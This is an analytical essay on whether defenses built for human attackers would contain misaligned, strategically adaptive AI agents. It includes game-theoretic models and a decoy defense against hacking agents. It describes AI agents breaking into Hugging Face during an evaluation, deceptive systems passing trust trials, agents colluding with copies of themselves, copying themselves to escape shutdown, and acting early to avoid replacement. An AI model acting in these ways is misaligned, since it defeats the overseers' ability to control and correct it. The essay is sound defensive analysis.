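# Defenses built for human attackers and accidents against strategically adaptive AI agents

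## The claim that ordinary defenses also protect against misaligned AI

Modern societies protect themselves against crime, disease and financial collapse mostly at the places where harm would happen. Software companies patch flaws in their programs, mail providers filter out fraudulent messages, laboratories lock up dangerous pathogens, and banks require a second signature on large payments. Engineers and regulators developed these measures over decades to guard against accidents and human attackers. Researchers disagree about whether the same measures would contain an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues goals its makers never wanted. Some think the measures would largely suffice, while critics answer that such a system would study them and find ways around them.

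### Terms

An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In one of their examples, a game-playing agent rewarded for earning points in a boat race learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions directs the system, and from an accident, in which something breaks down.

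A downstream defense is protection placed where the harm would occur, outside the AI model. For example, a spam filter can stop a fraudulent email whether a teenager, a criminal gang or a language model wrote it. The counterpart is a model-level safeguard, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) defines resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. A hospital that keeps treating patients from paper records after an intruder disables its computers is resilient, even though it failed to keep the intruder out. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) distinguishes security, which tries to prevent a breach, from resilience, which is about continuing and recovering after one. Both draw on the same limited time, computing power and human attention, so a defender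 who devotes more to one may have less for the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats resilience across society as one of several layers of defense, and describes current efforts to build it as uneven and largely untested.

A bounded adversary is an attacker who has limited skill, time, numbers or patience, or is unwilling to risk punishment. A thief who tries car doors along a street steals from the unlocked cars and leaves the rest, because breaking into a locked car takes longer and someone might see him. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that computer security has long relied on similar limits. It takes expertise and manual labor to develop a sophisticated exploit, which is a working method of breaking in through a software flaw. The attackers who stole data from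 the credit bureau Equifax needed months. Human attackers therefore either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against thousands, and defenders assumed that nobody had the resources to tailor an attack to every target.

A strategically adaptive agent observes a defense and picks the option that best serves its goal given that defense. For example, a driver might learn where the speed cameras are and slow down only there. The cameras still work at those spots but do little for the road in between. A human burglar can be both bounded and adaptive. The worry about AI is that an agent could adapt while having few of the human bounds.

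*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that attackers commonly undermined machine learning defenses soon after their release, mainly because the designers had not tested them against adaptive attacks, the survey's term for attacks by someone who already knows the defense in use. These defenses protected AI models, so the finding applies to banks and laboratories only by analogy.

### The thesis and the reasons for it

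Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity that may transform the economy, but over decades and under the control of people and organizations. On this view, they write, "the primary defense against misalignment, again, lies downstream." Defenses that protect power grids and computer networks from criminals who use AI would also protect them from an AI that causes harm without a criminal directing it. The word "again" refers to their discussion of misuse, which supplies a good part of the supporting argument.

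That argument starts from the information a model receives. In phishing, for example, attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords. An attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out employees who have posted a lot about themselves, has a model write each of them a personal email, and then uses the passwords that the victims type in. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's own software. The model receives a request for a persuasive email, with no information that would distinguish fraud from marketing.

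A developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data. This would break the security rule of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and it would create a new way for that data to leak. So Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defenses elsewhere, in mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that refuse unauthorized access, and staff who can recognize fraudulent messages. For biological weapons, they focus on the stage where someone has to obtain materials.

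Zhuo and colleagues are just as skeptical of model-level safeguards, partly for other reasons. Anyone with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can undo its safety training with a little more training. An attacker can also spread a harmful plan over many harmless-looking steps. But they think ordinary defenses are inadequate too. In their view, human-scale defense cannot match attacks at the scale of AI agents, and defenders need hacking agents of their own.

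The argument from missing context is somewhat weaker for misalignment. The plan for a phishing campaign exists outside the model, so inspecting the model cannot reveal it, but a misaligned system's plan, if it has one, comes from the model itself. Training and inspecting the model might therefore address the source of the problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count the ability to examine a system's internals among the defender's advantages. The claim that downstream defenses should also be the primary ones against misalignment needs support from other arguments.

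The claim rests partly on layered defenses, since a harmful plan would have to get past many separate barriers. If three barriers each miss one attempt in ten and fail independently, together they let through one in a thousand. The assumption of independence is weak against an agent that knows all three barriers, because the agent can look for an attempt that they all miss.

Institutions also provide part of the protection. Companies and governments already apply financial controls and safety regulations to consequential decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of such decisions. They also expect organizations to give an AI system more consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let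 it run a factory.

A deceptive system, one that behaves well until it has gained power, could pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection as well as deception. The controls around big decisions also depend on people who can say no, so they rely on the essay's prediction that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

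Strengthening ordinary defenses is also prudent because a better-defended hospital network, for example, is worth having even if there is no risk of catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero.

The events of 2026 most weakened the institutional reason. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) maintain that such incidents are primarily a security problem and that known methods of control would have prevented this one. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The second concession weakens the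 argument from gradual trust, since these agents did their damage in a test, before anyone had given them a more trusted role. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had already granted that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended. The thesis is therefore partly a proposal, because many of the defenses it relies on have yet to be built.

### The objection

Critics reply that all of these protections were calibrated to human attackers. A lock only has to hold until a burglar gives up, and a fraud check has to make fraud not worth the trouble for someone who risks prison. An optimizing agent need not tire, can run as many copies at once, and can learn from each failed attempt what to try next. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario AI 2027, argues that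 ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can make simplifying assumptions: they know for certain who some of their friends and enemies are, no enemy will spend a nation state's resources on them in particular, and hackers never fully escape the law. A hostile superintelligence would violate these assumptions, and defending against it would be more like defending against an intelligence service such as the Mossad than like filtering spam.

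### Any value, enough value, and for how long

Asking whether a defense "works" against a strategically adaptive agent combines three questions: whether the defense keeps any of its value, whether it keeps enough, and for how long.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that ordinary defenses keep some value. The AI Futures Project says control (measures such as monitoring an AI and restricting what it can do) is an important part of a safety plan. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. Showing that some defense stops some attacks therefore doesn't resolve most of the dispute.

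Whether the value is enough depends on how many attempts there are and how much harm one success would do. A mail filter that stops 99 percent of fraudulent messages lets through one in a hundred, which is ten thousand if a million are sent. A bank can write off some fraud as a cost of business, but even one release of a contagious pathogen might be intolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor call downstream defenses "primary", which is a much stronger claim than that they have some value. A high rate of blocked attacks does not establish that claim unless we also know the number of attempts and the stakes.

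How long a defense holds depends on how fast attackers learn and how fast defenders repair it. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* assumes that no system can stay impenetrable indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with the growing abilities of AI, given the right investment and policy. The AI Futures Project considers control most appropriate to an early stage, while AI is close to human level, and values it as a way to gain time. They could agree on how well a given network holds today and still disagree about next year. *Agentic AI Security* describes a discouraging record, in which a defense can look effective when it is published and fail as soon as someone studies it.

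### Present agents and superintelligence

Much of the disagreement about duration comes from people having different AI systems in mind. Today's agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on computers, often well and sometimes badly. Superintelligence is hypothetical. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the research institute MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. People who expect it soon usually expect the route summarized in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), in which AI takes over most of the work of building better AI and the feedback loop quickly produces systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

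Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the concept of superintelligence is coherent. They argue that intelligence has no single scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always extended with tools. An advanced AI should therefore be compared with a group of people who also have AI. The AI Futures Project replies that a concept with vague boundaries can still apply clearly in extreme cases, just as nobody needs an exact definition of size to say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. It adds that nothing suggests ability stops at the human level.

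Being better than people at one task is a much weaker condition, and defenders have faced it before. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input to expose its flaws, have for years searched at a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers were freely available to everyone and became a standard defensive tool. That precedent is some evidence about narrow superhuman skill in finding flaws, but very little about a system that also surpasses its opponents in planning, persuasion and concealment.

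Several arguments hold for only one kind of system. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that the rogue agents of 2026 were discovered while still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. This gives no reason to expect the same of a system that can hide its actions better than investigators can detect them. The argument from gradual trust likewise works only if testers can tell good behavior from a convincing imitation. On the other side, the claim that security practices break down against a vastly more capable adversary applies only to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed minimally intelligent and did not act as an agent.

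The argument from scale does not depend on superintelligence. Zhuo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants money, has no nation state behind him, and runs agents that make mistakes and often fail. Each attempt costs so little that the attacker profits even at a low success rate, and small, badly maintained systems that human attackers used to ignore become worth attacking. A misaligned agent with enough computing power could also make many attempts and tolerate frequent failure, even if its goal were something other than money.

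## How an attacker who learns and chooses changes the value of a defense

A defense can lose much of its value once an attacker finds out about it, because he can then pick another target or wait for a better moment. A flood wall, by contrast, keeps the value its engineers calculated for as long as the river stays the same. Operations researchers worked out much of the theory of this difference after September 11, 2001, when the United States had to decide which cities, ports and power stations to protect from terrorists. They had human attackers in mind, but their models describe an attacker only by his goal, information and options, so the models fit a strategically adaptive AI agent at least as well.

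### Chance and choice

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites in two situations. In the first, harm strikes each site with a fixed probability, as a storm does, and the defender wants the lowest expected loss. The best policy is then to concentrate spending on the sites where it has the most effect. In the second, an adversary picks the site, and the defender wants the lowest worst-case loss. The best policy is then to spread the spending to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable sites. Many defenders divide the budget in proportion to some measure of importance, which is not optimal in either situation.

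Suppose an attack on one site would cause a loss of 100 and an attack on a second site a loss of 80. The defender has 40 units of protection, and each unit reduces the loss from an attack on the site where it is placed by 1. If attacks follow fixed probabilities, 0.2 for the first site and 0.8 for the second, a unit lowers the expected loss by 0.2 at the first site and by 0.8 at the second, so the defender should put all 40 units at the second. This lowers the expected loss from 84 to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

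An attacker who chooses a target will hit the first site and cause the full 100, as if the defender had bought nothing. The same 40 units are therefore worth zero against this attacker, although they are worth 32 when chance determines which site is hit.

To lower the worst-case loss, the defender has to start with the first site. The first 20 units reduce the loss there from 100 to 80, the same as at the second site, and the remaining 20 must be split equally between the two. This gives a 30/10 split and a loss of 70 whichever site is attacked, so the expected and worst-case losses are both 70. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives the general rule that the defender finds the level θ at which bringing every site above θ down to θ uses exactly the whole budget, and spends nothing on sites already below θ. Here (100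 − θ) + (80 − θ) = 40, so θ = 70.

| Units on first / second site | Expected loss at fixed probabilities | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 0 / 40 | 52 | 100 |
| 40 / 0 | 76 | 80 |
| 22 / 18 (roughly in proportion to the losses) | 65 | 78 |
| 30 / 10 | 70 | 70 |

The defender could publish the 30/10 split, since an attacker who knew it would gain nothing. But the expected loss of 52 holds only if nobody learns the plan and acts on it.

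Compared with putting everything on the second site, the 30/10 split lowers the expected loss if the attacker chooses strategically but raises it by 18 units if the attacks are random. If the probability of a strategic attacker is q, the expected loss is 52 + 48q with everything on the second site and 70 with the split. The split is therefore better when the chance of a strategic attacker exceeds 37.5 percent.

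*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) presents a more realistic version of this calculation, using estimates of expected property losses from terrorism in 47 American urban areas and the $675 million that the federal government granted those areas in 2004. In one illustration, a non-strategic attacker strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, and a defender who is certain of facing this attacker spends everything on those two cities. A strategic attacker sees the defenses and strikes where the expected loss is highest. If there is an 80 percent chance that the attacker is strategic, the defender spreads the money across six cities, lowering the expected loss from an attack to the same $21 million in each.

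They then compared the losses from mistaking one type of attacker for the other. In their main examples, planning for a strategic attacker gave the lower expected loss unless the chance of a non-strategic one was above 73 percent. The threshold stayed above 58 percent when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge extreme cases where it falls below half. Overestimating an attacker's cunning therefore usually did less damage than underestimating it. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the attacker values each city exactly as the government does and that nothing can deter him. Human attackers usually fall between the two types, and in laboratory security games people tend to favor better targets but don't always find the best one.

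### Estimates that change what the attacker does

The US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. Experts estimate the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack would do. The risk is the product of these three numbers. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that an attacker may respond to the estimate or may know things the experts do not.

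Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He carries out the one in the middle. Any ranking the experts produce is then self-defeating, because this attacker never chooses the attacks at the top. Another attacker may have no idea what would work and attempt whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted his choice just as accurately if he believed it came from the experts. Because both attackers might see the same estimates, a defender cannot infer the risk from the estimates without knowing how the attacker uses them.

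Patience matters even if the estimates stay secret. When conditions vary from day to day, an attacker may strike only when his chance of success is at least p. Someone who sets p at 0.9 waits longer than someone who sets it at 0.3, but succeeds more often when he strikes. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the attacker, and a record of attacks by impatient people understates how likely a patient agent's attack would be to succeed against the same defense.

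Brown and Cox's main example has two targets, A and B, which could be two port cities. Both sides know that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either defend one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or defend both lightly, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker can attack only once and cares only about succeeding.

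If the attacker can learn nothing more, he attacks B. Heavy defense of B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, and light defense of both saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the conventional advice to concentrate on the more likely target is correct in this case.

Now suppose the attacker can research B and learn for certain whether an attack there would work. There is a 0.6 probability that it would, in which case he attacks B. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, he attacks A, where he has a 30 percent chance of success. Heavy defense of B still saves 540,000 lives, but light defense of both now saves 576,000, because it also reduces the damage at A, saving another 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000.

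Finally, suppose the attacker can research both targets and prefers A when both attacks would work. He attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Heavy defense of B then saves only 378,000 lives, while light defense of both still saves 576,000.

| What the attacker can research | Lives saved, heavy defense of B | Lives saved, light defense of both | Expected deaths, heavy defense of B | Expected deaths, light defense of both |
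|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither target | 540,000 | 480,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 540,000 | 576,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both targets | 378,000 | 576,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox print only two of these results, the 540,000 and 576,000 for the attacker who can research B. The rest follow by arithmetic from the probabilities they give. Under the same heavy defense of B, expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 342,000 as the attacker learns more.

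The increase from 180,000 to 342,000 comes entirely from which target the attacker prefers when his research shows that either attack would work, which happens 18 percent of the time. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would prefer A, which has no defense. He would choose A even without research, since an attack there would kill 300,000 people on average and one on B only 60,000. An attacker who can choose his target can therefore defeat a concentrated defense even when he learns nothing about his chances.

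If the attacker's research could only refine his estimate for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and for A to 0.35 or 0.25, he would choose B every time, and heavy defense of B would remain the right policy. Brown and Cox say that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know, and pick the defense with the smallest maximum expected loss. Across the three cases in the table, this is light defense of both A and B, with a maximum expected loss of 144,000 deaths.

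Better information can also deter an attacker, but in this example it prevents only attacks that would have failed. An attacker who can research both targets finds 28 percent of the time that neither attack would work, so he doesn't attack. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, which Brown and Cox count as the lowest risk in the example. But the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the defender loses the chance to catch him in a failed attempt. Brown and Cox's broader suggestion, that a defender can discourage attacks by revealing credible information about his countermeasures, is more convincing. This works on an attacker who has something to lose by failing, but an AI agent might lose very little.

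Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders. In another of their invented examples, 46 percent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 percent of 1,011 type B attacks. Yet type B was the easier attack for everyone. Elite attackers succeeded 91 percent of the time with type B and 50 percent with type A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10 percent of the time with type B and 5 percent with type A. Type A had the higher overall success rate because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and very few of the type B attacks. A defender who saw only the totals would want to strengthen the defenses against type A, but pushing attackers toward type B would roughly double their success rate. Similarly, a hospital or laboratory may have a good security record only because skilled attackers went elsewhere. If so, its record would be a poor guide to how it would do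 against a skilled agent that chose to attack it.

### The case for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which had defended the department's method against the National Research Council. The council had recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defenses and choose accordingly. Ezell and colleagues agree that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating the probabilities from a baseline of current defenses, motives and capabilities, then reassessing them after each new defense. For example, if airliners carry countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, analysts should lower their estimate of the chance that terrorists will try such missiles.

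They also write that it is next to impossible to determine whether a terrorist group knows about a particular defense or has changed its plans because of it. They would therefore show decision makers the revised estimates alongside the baseline. They think numbers are better than the words analysts usually use. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, had meant odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department had understood something much lower. Kent then found that his coauthors' own odds ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

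Ezell and Collins (2011) continued the dispute in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor*. They objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would scale to real assessments. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quote these objections and reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about both, but a counterexample does not show how often real budgets are misallocated, or by how much.

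Reassessing after each new defense is a reasonable response to an attacker who adapts slowly. It helps less if the attacker replans faster than analysts can revise their estimates, as an AI agent might well do.

Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* keeps attack probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision. The defender lists what the attacker might want and believe, assigns a probability to each possibility, and works out the best attack in each case. The probability of an attack is the total probability of the cases in which that attack is best. Since the attacker's choice may depend on what he expects the defender to do, the defender may have to model the attacker's model of the defender, and so on until the defender has no more information to add. The method avoids game theory's standard assumption that each side knows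 the other's aims and beliefs, but it still requires some idea of what the attacker wants. This is already hard to work out for terrorists, and with a misaligned AI the defender may not even know that there is a hidden goal to model.

### Switching to another target

Substitution limits what defending any one target can achieve. In the example with losses of 100 and 80, even perfect protection of the first site lowers the worst-case loss by only 20, because the attacker moves to the second. A defender who measured success at the first site alone would credit the protection with preventing a loss of 100.

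*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the metal detectors installed in American airports in 1973 reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage takings and assassinations. It also found that fortifying embassies reduced one kind of hostage taking there but increased assassinations in the long run. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, the University of Alabama, describes the substitution of other attacks for hijackings after 1973 as one for one, so the detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents. The evidence is old and fairly thin. A review for Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures, and four of the five studies in the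 pooled analysis summarized by CrimeSolutions' *Metal detectors and security screenings* used data from 1968 to 1988.

Ordinary criminals switch much less. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found that crime moved elsewhere in 26 percent of 574 observations, while in 27 percent the benefit spread to places or times that the measure did not cover. When crime moved, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. A later review by CREST, a British center for security research, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found some sign of displacement in 38 of 69 studies. This share is higher, but CREST counted whole studies, and a single sign of displacement was enough for a study to be included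 in the 38.

Most of the displacement CREST found was to nearby places. Only one study detected a switch to a different kind of target, from homes to businesses, and only a few detected new tactics, so researchers know little about the kinds of substitution that would matter most with a capable attacker. In one suggestive case, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, and some of them bypassed checks or supplied access cards.

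A plausible explanation for the contrast is that many offenders act on opportunities they happen to see and lose interest when those disappear, while a terrorist group or smuggling ring keeps its goal after one route closes. A misaligned agent with a persistent goal would be more like the smuggling ring, so the reassuring average from studies of burglary and street crime should carry little weight in predicting what it would do. How much the agent could gain by switching depends on what other routes are open, which varies by domain.

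Measures that limit damage wherever an attack lands lose less of their value when attackers switch targets. This is one reason Brown and Cox want governments to spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more on resilience, such as ensuring that losing one substation does not black out a region. However, Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that the "all-hazards" approach, which looks for protections that work in every kind of emergency, does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond. A hospital with a single backup generator is ready for a storm, but an attacker who knows about the generator can disable it first.

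### What repeated attempts yield

The attacker in these models gets one attack. An agent that can make many attempts poses a further problem, and a short calculation shows how large it is.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability d, the defender catches the attacker and removes it for good, by arresting a person or shutting down a program. Otherwise the attempt fails without consequences and the attacker tries again. Call the probability of eventual success P. Either the first attempt succeeds, or, with probability 1 − s − d, the attacker is back where it started and its chance is again P. Therefore

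P = s + (1 − s − d) × P, which gives P = s / (s + d).

Suppose a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, so that s = 0.01. If the defender removes the attacker in one attempt out of five (d = 0.2), the attacker eventually succeeds with probability 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5 percent. If the defender removes the attacker only once in a thousand attempts (d = 0.001), that probability is 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91 percent. The defense is equally strong in both cases, but the probability of eventual success depends only on the ratio of s to d. If d is zero, the attacker eventually succeeds for any s above zero.

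Bank robbery shows how much protection can come from removing attackers. The barnoldlaw blog post *Bank jobs* (2012) reports a study by the economists Reilly, Rickman and Witt in which a career robber in Britain was likely to be in prison after four raids. If "likely" means a chance of at least one half, d is at least about 0.16 per raid. The University of Sussex's account of the same study, *Robbing banks does pay* (2012), gives average proceeds of £20,331 and says that a third of raids yielded nothing, so most raids did yield money. The banks were not very good at stopping robberies, and losses stayed down because robbers soon went to prison.

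Giving up has the same effect as removal. If each attempt ends in success with probability s, removal with probability d, or giving up with probability g, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability s / (s + d + g). With s = 0.01, d = 0.001 and g = 0.1, that is 9 percent, compared with 91 percent if the attacker never gives up. A defense that looks strong against people may owe much of its record to attackers giving up, and would lose that part of its value against an agent that does not get discouraged.

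The chance of a successful attack also rises with the number of attackers. At d = 0.2, a single attacker has a 5 percent chance. If twenty copies of an agent attack independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.952^20, or about 38 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 62 percent. Several agents took part in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so attacks by groups of agents are no longer hypothetical.

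These figures all assume that s and d stay constant and that both the attempts and the copies are independent. Real attacks violate all of these assumptions. Some violations help the attacker and others help the defender.

An attacker that learns raises s, its chance of success on each attempt. Suppose this chance starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure. At a removal probability of d = 0.2, learning raises the chance of eventual success from 5 to about 16 percent. At d = 0.001, it raises it from 91 to about 99 percent. Frequent removal limits learning because few attackers survive long enough to benefit.

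An attacker can also choose its method to reduce d. A cautious technique that halves the chance of success per attempt but makes removal ten times less likely raises the chance of eventual success. With s = 0.005 and d = 0.02, that chance is 20 percent instead of 5 percent. A defender who tracked only the success rate of individual attempts would think that security had improved.

Attempts may depend on each other because they all face the same defense. Suppose half of all targets are impossible to break into and the other half have s = 0.02. The average chance per attempt is still 1 percent, but an attacker stuck with one random target and d = 0.001 succeeds only 48 percent of the time, because persistence doesn't help against a target with no weakness. Eliminating a flaw completely therefore has an advantage over making it harder to exploit. Substitution reduces this advantage, because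 an attacker that can switch targets will eventually reach a weak one.

Dependence between copies can help either side. If all twenty try the same trick, and it works for all of them or for none, they do no better than one copy. If catching one copy lets the defender shut down all of them, and they make their attempts one at a time, the group's chance of success falls back to 5 percent. But if the copies share what they learn, each failure raises s for the rest, even if the defender removes the copy that failed.

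The defender can learn as well. Suppose he studies each failed attempt and repairs enough to halve the attacker's chance on the next one. The chances are then 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, which add up to 2 percent. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is therefore at most 2 percent, even if the defender never catches anyone. With d = 0.001 and no repairs, that chance was 91 percent. For this to work, the defender has to notice the failed attempts, work out which weakness they were testing, and fix it before the next attempt.

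## Which human limits existing defenses rely on

How often attackers give up or get caught can matter more than how well a defense stops each attempt. For human attackers, both rates depend on limits such as fatigue, fear and a shortage of helpers. Designers of defenses have relied on these limits for so long that they rarely mention them, but AI agents have only some of the same limits.

### Seven limits of human attackers

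Many organizations take weeks to install a patch after a software company announces a flaw. This delay is safe only if few people have the skill to exploit the flaw in the meantime, and AI agents increasingly have that skill. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the addresses of 40 web applications, each with a critical flaw, without telling it what the applications or the flaws were. It broke into 26 of them. ARTEX, a free attack program that runs on a language model, broke into 20, with about 20 minutes for each. The flaws dated from 2023 and 2024, so the models may have learned about some of them in training. But criminals and spies were using ARTEX in real attacks within weeks of its release in July 2026.

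People also have limited attention, get tired, and lose track of what they have tried. ReSCIND, a program at the American intelligence research funding agency IARPA, tries to exploit these limits. IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* describes defenses that use attackers' biases to make them waste time and effort. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), earlier research focused on attackers' skill and gave too little weight to their states of mind. An AI agent doesn't get tired, although it can keep only a limited amount of text in working memory.

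Banks often check a customer's identity by phone, which works partly because criminals are few. A gang of five can impersonate only a handful of customers at a time, so the bank's staff can investigate suspicious calls one by one. An AI agent can make as many calls at once as its computing power allows.

Some employers give people access to sensitive systems only after years of good conduct. Few thieves have the patience to do an honest job for that long. Waiting would not deter an AI agent, but its developer might replace it with a newer model within a year. An agent that expected this could have a reason to act early, even though its chances of success were still poor.

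Audits usually find a theft only after it has happened, so they protect an employer mainly because accountants fear punishment. No court can imprison an AI agent. The threat of shutdown or retraining might deter it if either would defeat its goal, but an agent that expects its developer to replace it anyway has less to lose.

When a bank requires two people to approve a large payment, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and anyone he approaches may report him. An AI agent faces the same obstacle if the second approver is a person, whom it would have to deceive or persuade. But if the second approver is a copy of the same model, it may collude with the agent without any persuasion.

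Finally, most physical harm requires physical action and materials. A lock on a laboratory freezer stops anyone who can't get into the room, and scarce materials such as enriched uranium are hard for even a clever buyer to obtain. This limit applies to AI agents more than the others do, because a program on a server has to hire or trick people, or control robots, to act physically. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry, where someone may have to build robots and refit factories, but it doesn't expect these barriers to hold.

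### Limits that AI agents have instead

Every copy of an agent runs on computer chips that somebody owns. The most capable models run in large data centers, where the operator can see how much computing power each customer uses and can stop a program. A defender who finds a rogue agent there may be able to shut down all of its copies at once, which no police force can do to a criminal gang. This advantage disappears if the agent copies itself to machines whose owners don't know about it or don't care, and open-weight models can run on anyone's hardware from the start.

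AI agents also have uneven judgment. They can find an obscure flaw in a program and then fall for a trick that an experienced human attacker would suspect. Roh and colleagues built a defense that exploits this weakness. Before each attack, two AI agents read the application's code, planned decoys such as fake pages and fake passwords, and marked the spots they considered risky. An ordinary program then watched the traffic. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a marked spot, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

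The decoys cut the number of real applications that Claude Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 of 40 to 5, and the number ARTEX broke into from 20 to none, though only 31 of the 40 ARTEX runs with decoys were valid. On 20 other applications that were not used to design the defense, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to none. In about half of its runs against the decoys, ARTEX found a working exploit but used it on the decoy copy.

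Although the attackers' instructions warned them to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had labeled something else as a decoy, so awareness of decoys did not prevent the mistake.

These are large effects, but they come from attackers that had one try at each defense and never changed their identity. Roh and colleagues point out that an attacker who switched to a new address would start over as an unknown visitor. An agent that could compare results across many attempts might also learn to recognize the decoys. Developers are working to improve their models' judgment for commercial reasons, so a defense that relies on poor judgment may not last.

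### Patrols against an imperfect attacker

Game theorists have studied how much a defender gains by counting on an attacker's mistakes, and how much he loses if the attacker doesn't make them. They use a model called a security game, in which a defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a random patrol, such as guarding the first gate on 60 percent of days. The attacker watches long enough to learn the percentages, then picks a target without knowing where the guards are that day. *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) describes two systems based on this model, one for the police at Los Angeles International Airport and one for the US Coast Guard in Boston.

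If a guard covers target i with probability x_i, and the attacker gains R_i when the target is unguarded and receives P_i (a negative number) when it is guarded, his expected payoff from attacking it is

U_i = x_i × P_i + (1 − x_i) × R_i.

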